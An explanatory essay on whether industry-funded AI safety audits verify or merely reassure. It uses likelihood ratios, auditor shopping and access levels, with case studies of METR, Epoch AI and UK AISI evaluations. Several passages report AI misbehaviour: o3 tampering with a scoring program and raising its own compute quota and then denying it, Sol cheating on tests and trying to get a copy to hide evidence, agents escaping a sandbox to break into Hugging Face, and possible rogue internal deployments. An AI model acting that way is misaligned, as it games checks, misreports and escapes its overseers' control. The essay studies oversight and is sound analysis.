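# Whether AI safety audits commissioned or funded by the industry verify or only reassure

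## What an audit can show and how to tell verification from reassurance

An audit is an examination of an organisation's claims or practices against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, and shoppers on audits of dairies and toy factories, because they cannot check for themselves. A similar practice has developed in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the state of the art. They publish their own accounts of these models' dangers and safeguards, and increasingly report that outsiders have examined the models too.

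Outside evaluators mostly work on the company's terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the practice as it stood at the end of 2025 and found that developers take part voluntarily and negotiate confidential contracts with evaluators one at a time, and that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in more being done but little interest in exposing how weak the present ones are. Anyone who reads a favourable report therefore has to consider whether it would still have been favourable if the company's claim were false. Even when an audit is honest and competent, the report might probably have been the same.

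### Who audits whom

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the organisation, and ISO (2025), the international standards body, keeps this classification in a draft revision of its auditing guideline. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. It can use outside consultants as long as they act on its behalf, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Customers, or people working for them, carry out second-party audits. External, independent bodies such as certifiers and government agencies carry out third-party audits, according to a definition reproduced by ERA, the European Union's railway agency. A developer's own safety review is therefore first-party, while a bank's examination of a chatbot supplier before signing a contract is second-party. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or the UK government's AI Security Institute would count as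 a third party.

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a report by a US government agency, says that companies assessing themselves have better access to the relevant material than outsiders do, but warns that they may judge their own work more leniently.

The classification does not cover who pays for an audit. A third-party auditor may well depend on fees from the company it audits, and according to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, this is the case for most third-party audits of algorithms today. Two more terms are therefore needed. An audit is self-commissioned if the company under audit chooses and engages the auditor, and industry-funded if the company, its customers or a body financed by its industry pays. An audit can be third-party, self-commissioned and industry-funded at the same time.

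A company and an outside reviewer can also divide the work of an audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A company that runs its own tests and sends the results to an outside reviewer has handed over only the judging.

### From contract to follow-up

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. Most outside work for AI developers has consisted of evaluations, and they often supply an audit's evidence. But if a team queries a model for three weeks and finds no sign that it can help with a novel attack, that result covers one model under one set of conditions. The worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. An auditor, by contrast,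 starts from a claim, such as "we release no model that fails these tests", and asks whether the tests were sound, whether the company ran them as described, whether customers get the same model that the testers had, and whether an executive approved an exception.

An audit starts with a contract that sets fees, confidentiality and publication rights. The parties then agree on which claims, models, period and practices the audit will cover. Next, the company provides the agreed access, which might be through the interface that paying customers use, a locked-down laptop or a desk in its own offices. The auditors then run tests, with document review and interviews if the scope includes them. At AI developers, this stage rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often takes only days, according to Brundage and colleagues.

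The company then reads a draft. It can fairly ask to correct factual errors and add missing context, but it can also use this review to soften the conclusion, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document its objections. When the report is released, the board in older industries commonly gets the full version and outsiders get a shorter one. A company with a right to redact can have material removed before publication. Finally, the auditor follows up to check that the company has fixed the problems and that the conclusion still holds. AI developers and their evaluators have seldom reached this step. Their assessments have covered systems at a single point in time, and developers keep changing those systems afterwards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), there is little consensus on how to run outside evaluations, what they should cover or how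 to disclose the results.

### The likelihood ratio

How much a clean report should move anybody depends on two probabilities. One is the chance that the public sees a clean report if the company's claim is true, and the other is the chance that it sees one if the claim is false. Call them the true-pass rate and the false-pass rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies it by the odds one held before:

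odds after the report = odds before × P(clean report | claim true) / P(clean report | claim false)

A lenient auditor and a strict one could issue identically worded clean reports that justify different levels of belief. Suppose someone thinks a company's claim is 80% likely to be true before any audit, which is odds of 4 to 1, and either auditor would give a true claim a clean report 95% of the time. If the lenient auditor would also pass a false claim 90% of the time, its clean report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. That raises the odds to 4.2 to 1 and belief from 80% to 81%. If the strict auditor would pass a false claim only 10% of the time, its clean report multiplies the original odds by 9.5, which raises them to 38 to 1 and belief to 97%.

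Verification is an audit result that would probably have been different if the company's claim had been false. Reassurance is a result that raises confidence even though it would probably have been the same if the claim had been false. (Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for any checking of a claim, including by methods that could never have shown it to be false.) The dividing line is a false-pass rate, the chance that a false claim would pass, of one half. Which side of that line an audit falls on matters less than how much more likely a pass is when the claim is true than when it is false.

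A reassuring report can be correct. In the example, the claim behind the lenient auditor's clean report is sound 81% of the time. But the report raises that probability by only one percentage point, which becomes a problem when people act as though it had raised it by seventeen. Harshness alone doesn't make an audit informative either. An auditor who fails nine companies in ten regardless of their merits has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a pass from that auditor is no evidence that a company's claim is sound.

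An adverse report also shifts belief more when it comes from the strict auditor. It would cut belief in the claim from 80% to 18%, while one from the lenient auditor would cut it only to 67%. This is because the lenient auditor flags few claims of any kind, and flags true ones half as often as false ones. These figures assume that the adverse report is published.

### Auditor shopping

Auditor shopping means choosing or replacing auditors to get a favourable result. It can undo much of the benefit of strict auditing even if no auditor misbehaves. Suppose a company hires five strict auditors who make independent errors, and publishes only a clean report. If the claim is true, the company is almost certain to get at least one. If the claim is false, each auditor catches it with probability 0.9, so all five catch it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the remaining 41% of cases, the company has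 a clean report to publish. The likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to about 2.4, and a reader who understands the arrangement should be about 91% confident in the claim rather than 97%. With seven auditors, the false-pass rate would be 52%, and the published report would serve as reassurance even though every auditor was strict.

The damage comes from the freedom to withhold reports. If the same reader had seen all five reports, one clean and four adverse, their belief in the claim would have fallen to well under 1%.

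Real auditors do not err independently, because they read the same papers and use the same methods. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling to account for this: n auditors whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five auditors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two. The paper cites a study in which nine language models from seven families, used as judges, carried roughly two independent votes. Shared blind spots mean a company gains less from shopping for a favorable auditor, since a second opinion tends to repeat the first. They also make five clean reports weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

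The calculation also makes a more generous assumption, that all five auditors are equally strict. If one of them is lenient, with the 90% false-pass rate from before, the chance that a false claim gets at least one clean report rises to 93%, and belief in the claim drops back to 81%. A company that already knows which auditor is lenient can hire that one and avoid paying the other four.

### Seven questions about the terms

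Outsiders usually can't measure an AI audit's two pass rates, and the percentages above are invented for illustration. The audit's terms are easier to find out, and seven questions about them give a fair idea of whether the audit verifies or only reassures.

1. Who chooses the auditor? If the company does, it can choose for leniency, and an auditor who hopes for the next engagement has a reason to be gentle. Both raise the false-pass rate and leave the true-pass rate about where it was.

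2. Who pays? A fee that depended on a favourable result would push the false-pass rate towards 100%. A flat fee removes the crudest incentive and leaves the fear of losing the client. Other professions worry when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. In AI the currency is often access: an evaluator who takes no money still needs permission to test the next model. Direct evidence on payment is scarce, an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, being the main exception.

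3. Who sets the scope? A narrow scope can give a low false-pass rate for the claim under audit and a very high one for the claim that people care about. An auditor may establish that the public chatbot refuses to write malware. A company with a badly guarded internal model would pass that audit just as easily, so the result is almost no evidence that the company has its cyber risks in hand. Brundage and colleagues call the mistaken inference an abstraction error. They give other routes to it: the company changes a filter after the test, or connects a model that was safe in a chat window to tools that let it act.

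4. What may the auditor see? More access lowers the false-pass rate because there are fewer places to hide a problem. It can raise the true-pass rate as well. An auditor without the records may be unable to confirm a true claim, or may raise an alarm that one internal document would have settled.

5. Who decides what the public sees? A company with a veto can turn an adverse report into silence, and a company with a redaction right may be able to turn a mixed report into a clean one. Either way the false-pass rate goes up. The silence is hard to interpret too, since a company that buried a report looks just like one that never hired an auditor.

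6. Do affected people get a hearing? Users and workers know of failures that appear in no company file. Leaving them out raises the false-pass rate for claims about harm in everyday use, and makes much less difference to a claim about whether a model can help design a pathogen. NTIA would have auditors check whether the company consulted workers, consumers and communities. That is a weaker test than asking those people directly.

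7. Who checks the auditor? In a back-check, somebody else repeats the inspection to see whether the first auditor reported truthfully. Auditors who expect one have more to lose by passing a false claim. Back-checks are also about the only way to learn the false-pass rate before an accident reveals it.

A single case can produce several unfavourable answers. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only one outside investigation followed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that its terms gave three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. Under those terms, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public.

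### Levels of access

The most common and shallowest kind of auditor access is black-box access, in which the auditor sends queries to a system and reads the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least this much, because it gives the auditor concrete evidence about the system being audited, and the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same system as everyone else's and are treated the same way. Providers sometimes swap in a weaker model under heavy load, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

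Auditors who query a model can refute a claim about its safety far more easily than they can confirm one. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. After a thousand failed attacks, auditors still don't know whether a more skilled tester would have succeeded, whether the safeguard works on the company's other products, or whether the company has a more dangerous model that it does not sell.

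White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this access allows auditors to mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it, meaning train it further to see what it can be pushed into doing. Gray-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might include the model's written reasoning or the probabilities behind each word.

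Goyal and colleagues used simulations to test how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make, and their depth of access. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than access did. Access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. In detecting lies by four large language models, the main gain came from the first step into the hidden layers, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were not in the auditing network's training data. The first two tasks used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. But it makes sense that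 more data can substitute for internal access when the concern is an honest mistake, and mostly can't when a company may be cheating.

Even complete access to a model does not show an auditor how the company behaved, including who approved a release or what happened to unfavourable test results. To find that out, an auditor needs training documentation, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. Casper and colleagues call access to training and deployment information "outside-the-box" access. Its fullest form is employee-like access, which is close to what the company's own risk researchers have. An embedded evaluator uses this access while working inside the developer's offices and systems. Few outsiders have had anything close to it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems,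 which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards are adequate.

Records can show that a company broke its own rules, or that it picked its best results to publish. They are much worse at showing that nothing is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish who could have altered a record from what the record covers. If only the company holds the logs, an auditor may see everything in them and still be relying on the company's word. Their example of incomplete coverage is a program that downloads only the first part of a web page and then computes a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is correct and nobody has tampered with it, but it is evidence only about the part that was downloaded. Similarly, if a company did ten training runs, a perfect log of nine gives an auditor evidence about only those nine.

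Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, a four-step grading scale, to make this reliance on the company's word visible. Without such a scale, an audit report should at least describe the access the auditor had. Casper and colleagues think nobody can properly interpret an audit result without knowing what the auditor could see and do, and NTIA says much the same about scope and method.

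### The companies' case for limits

Developers have real reasons to limit what auditors can access, and security is the strongest. Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without any of the company's safeguards, and each outsider with access is one more person a thief could bribe or hack. Ordinary queries carry some risk too. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used them to extract training data, to work out a model's characteristics and to distil it, which means training a cheaper copy on its answers. The next reason is trade secrets, because an auditor with several AI companies as clients carries knowledge from one to another, even without meaning to. Privacy law and export controls also restrict what some auditors may see.

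There are also reasons to limit publication. A detailed account of how testers got past a biological-weapons safeguard also tells others how to do it, and auditors need to keep their test questions secret to reuse them. BSA, a trade association for software companies, made the self-interested but plausible argument to NTIA that forcing firms to publish their internal assessments would lead them to look less hard for problems.

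If an auditor could not see the company's internal models, a clean report is weak evidence about them, and it is equally weak whether the company was guarding against spies or against embarrassment. A good reason for limiting access is a reason to excuse the company, but it doesn't give the reader any more reason to believe the claim.

Concerns about secrecy may call for different audit arrangements rather than less scrutiny. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries and found public bodies more involved where information is sensitive, checking is costly, and outsiders could be badly hurt. In aviation, public bodies take part in every step. The comparison is descriptive and doesn't measure which regimes work best, but it suggests that close inspection is possible even when information must stay secret. Brundage and colleagues point to three ways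 of doing this: working on the company's premises, using "clean teams" like those in mergers, and using secure hardware on which auditor and developer can each keep their material from the other. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried the hardware approach, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people outside the companies work full-time on frontier safety evaluation. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and that of Apollo Research, a non-profit that specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. Many of the other people who could do the work own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit but allow them smaller, disclosed roles, since excluding them altogether might leave too few auditors. The small market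 also makes the first two questions more pressing, because an evaluator that falls out with one of the handful of frontier developers loses a large part of its potential work.

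## Tests that AI developers commission before release

AI developers usually bring in outside testers in the last days or weeks before a launch. The testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and get access to an unreleased version of the model. At release, the developer summarizes the findings in the system card, a document it writes about the model's abilities and risks. The testers may publish a fuller report on their own website.

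OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. One excerpt lets testers use their results in research only if OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. It also treats anything they discover by using a non-public model as confidential, and a version of a model counts as non-public until OpenAI releases that version to everyone. Testers often need a version without the usual safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI doesn't sell such versions, so results from them stay confidential even after the model launches. OpenAI says that it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check facts, but the clause doesn't limit its review to those purposes.

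### What developers want from the tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers, gives three purposes for outside testing: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's work by repeating a test, reviewing its design or following the argument from the results to the conclusion. In robustness testing, they examine a safety claim with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, outsiders provide skills or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biologist might help design a test of whether a model can assist with a pathogen. The Forum says that supplementation is less about evaluating claims, so a long list of outside partners in a system card may include several who never examined a safety claim.

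OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had trained the model further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment. Reviewers, including METR, instead spent several weeks examining the method and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. But the Forum acknowledges that reviewing a method can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test.

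The Forum leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the developer. It would also give assessors only the minimum information they need, so the developer being assessed decides how much they need.

### The testers and their money

A few organisations do most of this work. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deception. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests what models know about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Irregular, a venture-backed company called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests their hacking skills.

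OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some decline payment, but OpenAI doesn't name those that accept it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may still worry about losing business.

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says it relies mainly on donations, and its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though donors may pay out the commitments over several years. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from employees of AI companies if they weren't senior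 decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier developer.

METR accepts a great deal of free use of AI companies' models. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR said that this free use and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

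Testers also make mistakes that give developers some reason for caution. According to OpenAI, Irregular meant to keep a set of hacking exercises off the internet but misconfigured the environment, and the models got online. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

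### How long the testers get

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, rerun any that went wrong and find abilities that take longer to draw out. But longer testing ties up the developer's staff and may delay the launch.

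Tests before release can fall far short of the testers' own standards. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent evaluations that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, it agreed to five and reduced what it would examine, but then got only four, NPR reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that testing is rushed because the companies have all the bargaining power.

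### METR's tests from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measurement is the time horizon, which estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's own summary of METR's report in the system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR had 15 days and access to early versions of the model and a selection of OpenAI's internal test results.

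METR found o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, the model had to make a piece of code run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring program instead. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs to suggest that the model was hiding its abilities, but warned that outputs might not reveal such behavior. Checking reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR also said that tests on a finished model support only limited assurances about safety.

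The same system card includes unflattering findings from Apollo. In one scenario, o3 raised its own computing quota from 100 to 500 credits after being told not to change it, then denied having done so. But Apollo also thought o3 was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through such scheming, so the findings gave OpenAI little reason to hold the model back. Their publication is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a report that did give it reason to delay release.

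For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI filled the gap METR had pointed out and let METR read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated search of this text helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results could be misleading. METR expected the approach to need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

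METR gave OpenAI an interim report on August 1 and published its report on August 7. The public version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed these cuts in an online comment and said none affected the conclusions or the tone. He added that METR had not intended the report as robust formal oversight.

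A test can last two weeks and still leave little time for the final measurements. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and published a dated log. METR received an early version on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the later version and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

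METR judged that the model posed little risk of the kinds it had examined. It relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, for instance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them. If one had been false, METR might well have reached the same conclusion. METR measured the model's time horizon itself, however, and a much more capable model would probably have scored higher.

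When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to key parts of a METR questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) does not say how many days it had for testing. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public can rely on.

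METR had seen Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told it about internal incidents in which the model misbehaved. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports open misbehaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. This argument is somewhat convincing for misbehaviour that leaves traces but less so for a model that conceals evidence, and the incidents included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to do that. METR says it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks no ordinary pre-release test can settle whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

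### Three scores for one model

Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software setup. In some cases it extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score successful attempts that involved cheating, and it published the result under three scoring rules.

| What METR does with cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
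|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol scores far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know whether Sol can do a programmer's job, but someone worried about what Sol could get done by any available means has a reason to give cheating some credit. A third option, discarding the attempts that involved cheating, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

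Counting the cheating used to make much less difference. It raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.4, it raised the estimate from about 6 hours to 13, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For Sol, the estimate grew more than twentyfold. A developer who could choose between testers with different scoring rules could get a very different headline figure without anyone misreporting a result.

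METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. Because its own measurement had failed, METR had to rely more on OpenAI's. It said so, which lets readers discount the conclusion accordingly. The report would have been less informative, despite seeming more precise, if it had given only the 11.3 hours.

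### Who paid for FrontierMath

Developers can also fund the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI didn't disclose the funding until December 20, about six weeks after the release. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

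Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them. It said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. But a company that has a test's questions and answers could score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. For six weeks, readers also had no way of knowing that they should ask about this. Epoch AI later published the ownership terms and said it would withhold the solutions to some problems, so that it could check a developer's score on problems whose solutions the developer had never seen. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and amounts.

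When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released model for speed. The two scores came from different versions of o3, so the lower one doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier claim of 25% was false. Epoch AI was still willing to publish an awkward result about a company that had paid it. The funding was a smaller problem than the secrecy and OpenAI's access to the answers.

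### A tester that the public pays for

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it does not need fees or donations from the companies it tests. Before OpenAI released o3, the institute tested the model's skills in hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous work, and examined an early version of its safeguards. OpenAI writes in the system card that it "granted" the institute this access.

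Public funding hasn't given the institute more time with models or the authority to clear them for release. It had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a joint report on o1, an earlier OpenAI model, the American and British institutes said that nobody should read their results as showing whether the system was safe or fit to release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had tested one version, at one point in time, for a limited set of abilities.

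In 2026 the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that bypassed the safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. The institute published its evaluation, and OpenAI later cited the finding in its playbook as an example of how thorough such testing needs to be.

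Publishing a result like this makes a tester's favourable results more believable, because readers have seen it find and disclose a serious weakness. Outsiders can't tell from one case how often this happens, because they don't know whether the institute has withheld other findings. OpenAI also supplied the requests, so the test is weaker evidence about forms of misuse that the company hadn't thought of.

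Freedom to publish findings is of limited use to a tester without access to the model, and before release the developer controls that access. It decides which model to submit and for how long, and it can refuse the same tester next time. NPR found no law that requires outside evaluations. After release, anyone can examine a model, and METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without their involvement.

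Tests before release may miss many of the riskiest uses, because developers use their newest models internally first. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without any human knowing. The companies gave METR access voluntarily, and the study could not cover the internal models of a developer that refused it.

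## Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR examine the company's written argument that its models are safe enough, which tests of a finished model don't cover. Anthropic makes this argument in its published risk reports, which assess how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. METR reads a fuller version than the public gets and publishes a review. This is closer to an audit than a pre-release test is, because METR is checking a claim that Anthropic has made.

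### METR's reviews of the risk reports

The first review was part of a practice run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not quite negligible risk that the company's models would, on their own, take harmful actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR reported that Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what other readers would be missing.

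In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report, on Claude Opus 4.6: one dated February 11 and a revised one received on March 3. METR (2026) released both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, and promised a further review if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected METR's opinion. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have found it harder to tell what it thought of the report before Anthropic revised it.

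The next review was less favourable. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR read the report along with non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) again published an original review and an updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), has the same verdict, so the expected changes weren't enough. The risk could still be as low as Anthropic claimed, but an evaluator that only wanted to reassure people would probably not have published this verdict.

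In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that models with aims their developer didn't intend were unlikely to cause a disaster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none to its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote in summary that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

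Reviewers who read only the company's report can catch a weak argument, but they will probably miss evidence that the company left out. They also tend to consider only the subjects the company chose to cover. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd that Anthropic had not counted cyberattacks among the core dangers in its August report. A chapter-by-chapter review of that report would not correct the omission.

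### The claim that research had not doubled in speed

METR published a second review of the August report on November 5, this time of the section on automated research, and it had far more information to work with. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules on what precautions it will take as its models become more capable. One threshold in the policy is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems). In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace.

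Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

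In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had looked at the same figures as Anthropic and published a different conclusion.

But Anthropic sets the threshold itself and can change it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes to its policy since the previous report. An evaluator can show that a company has crossed its own threshold without establishing whether that threshold is set at the right level.

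The review drew on a longer investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for internal models, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, headcounts and internal documents on how much research AI was doing by itself. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in the subject met METR often and collected and analysed some of the data.

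The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

METR's main calculation used an Anthropic index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the team still concluded, partly from evidence METR couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

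Access to internal data made a difference. The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue this. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress, and its view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with less access might have published one of the earlier views.

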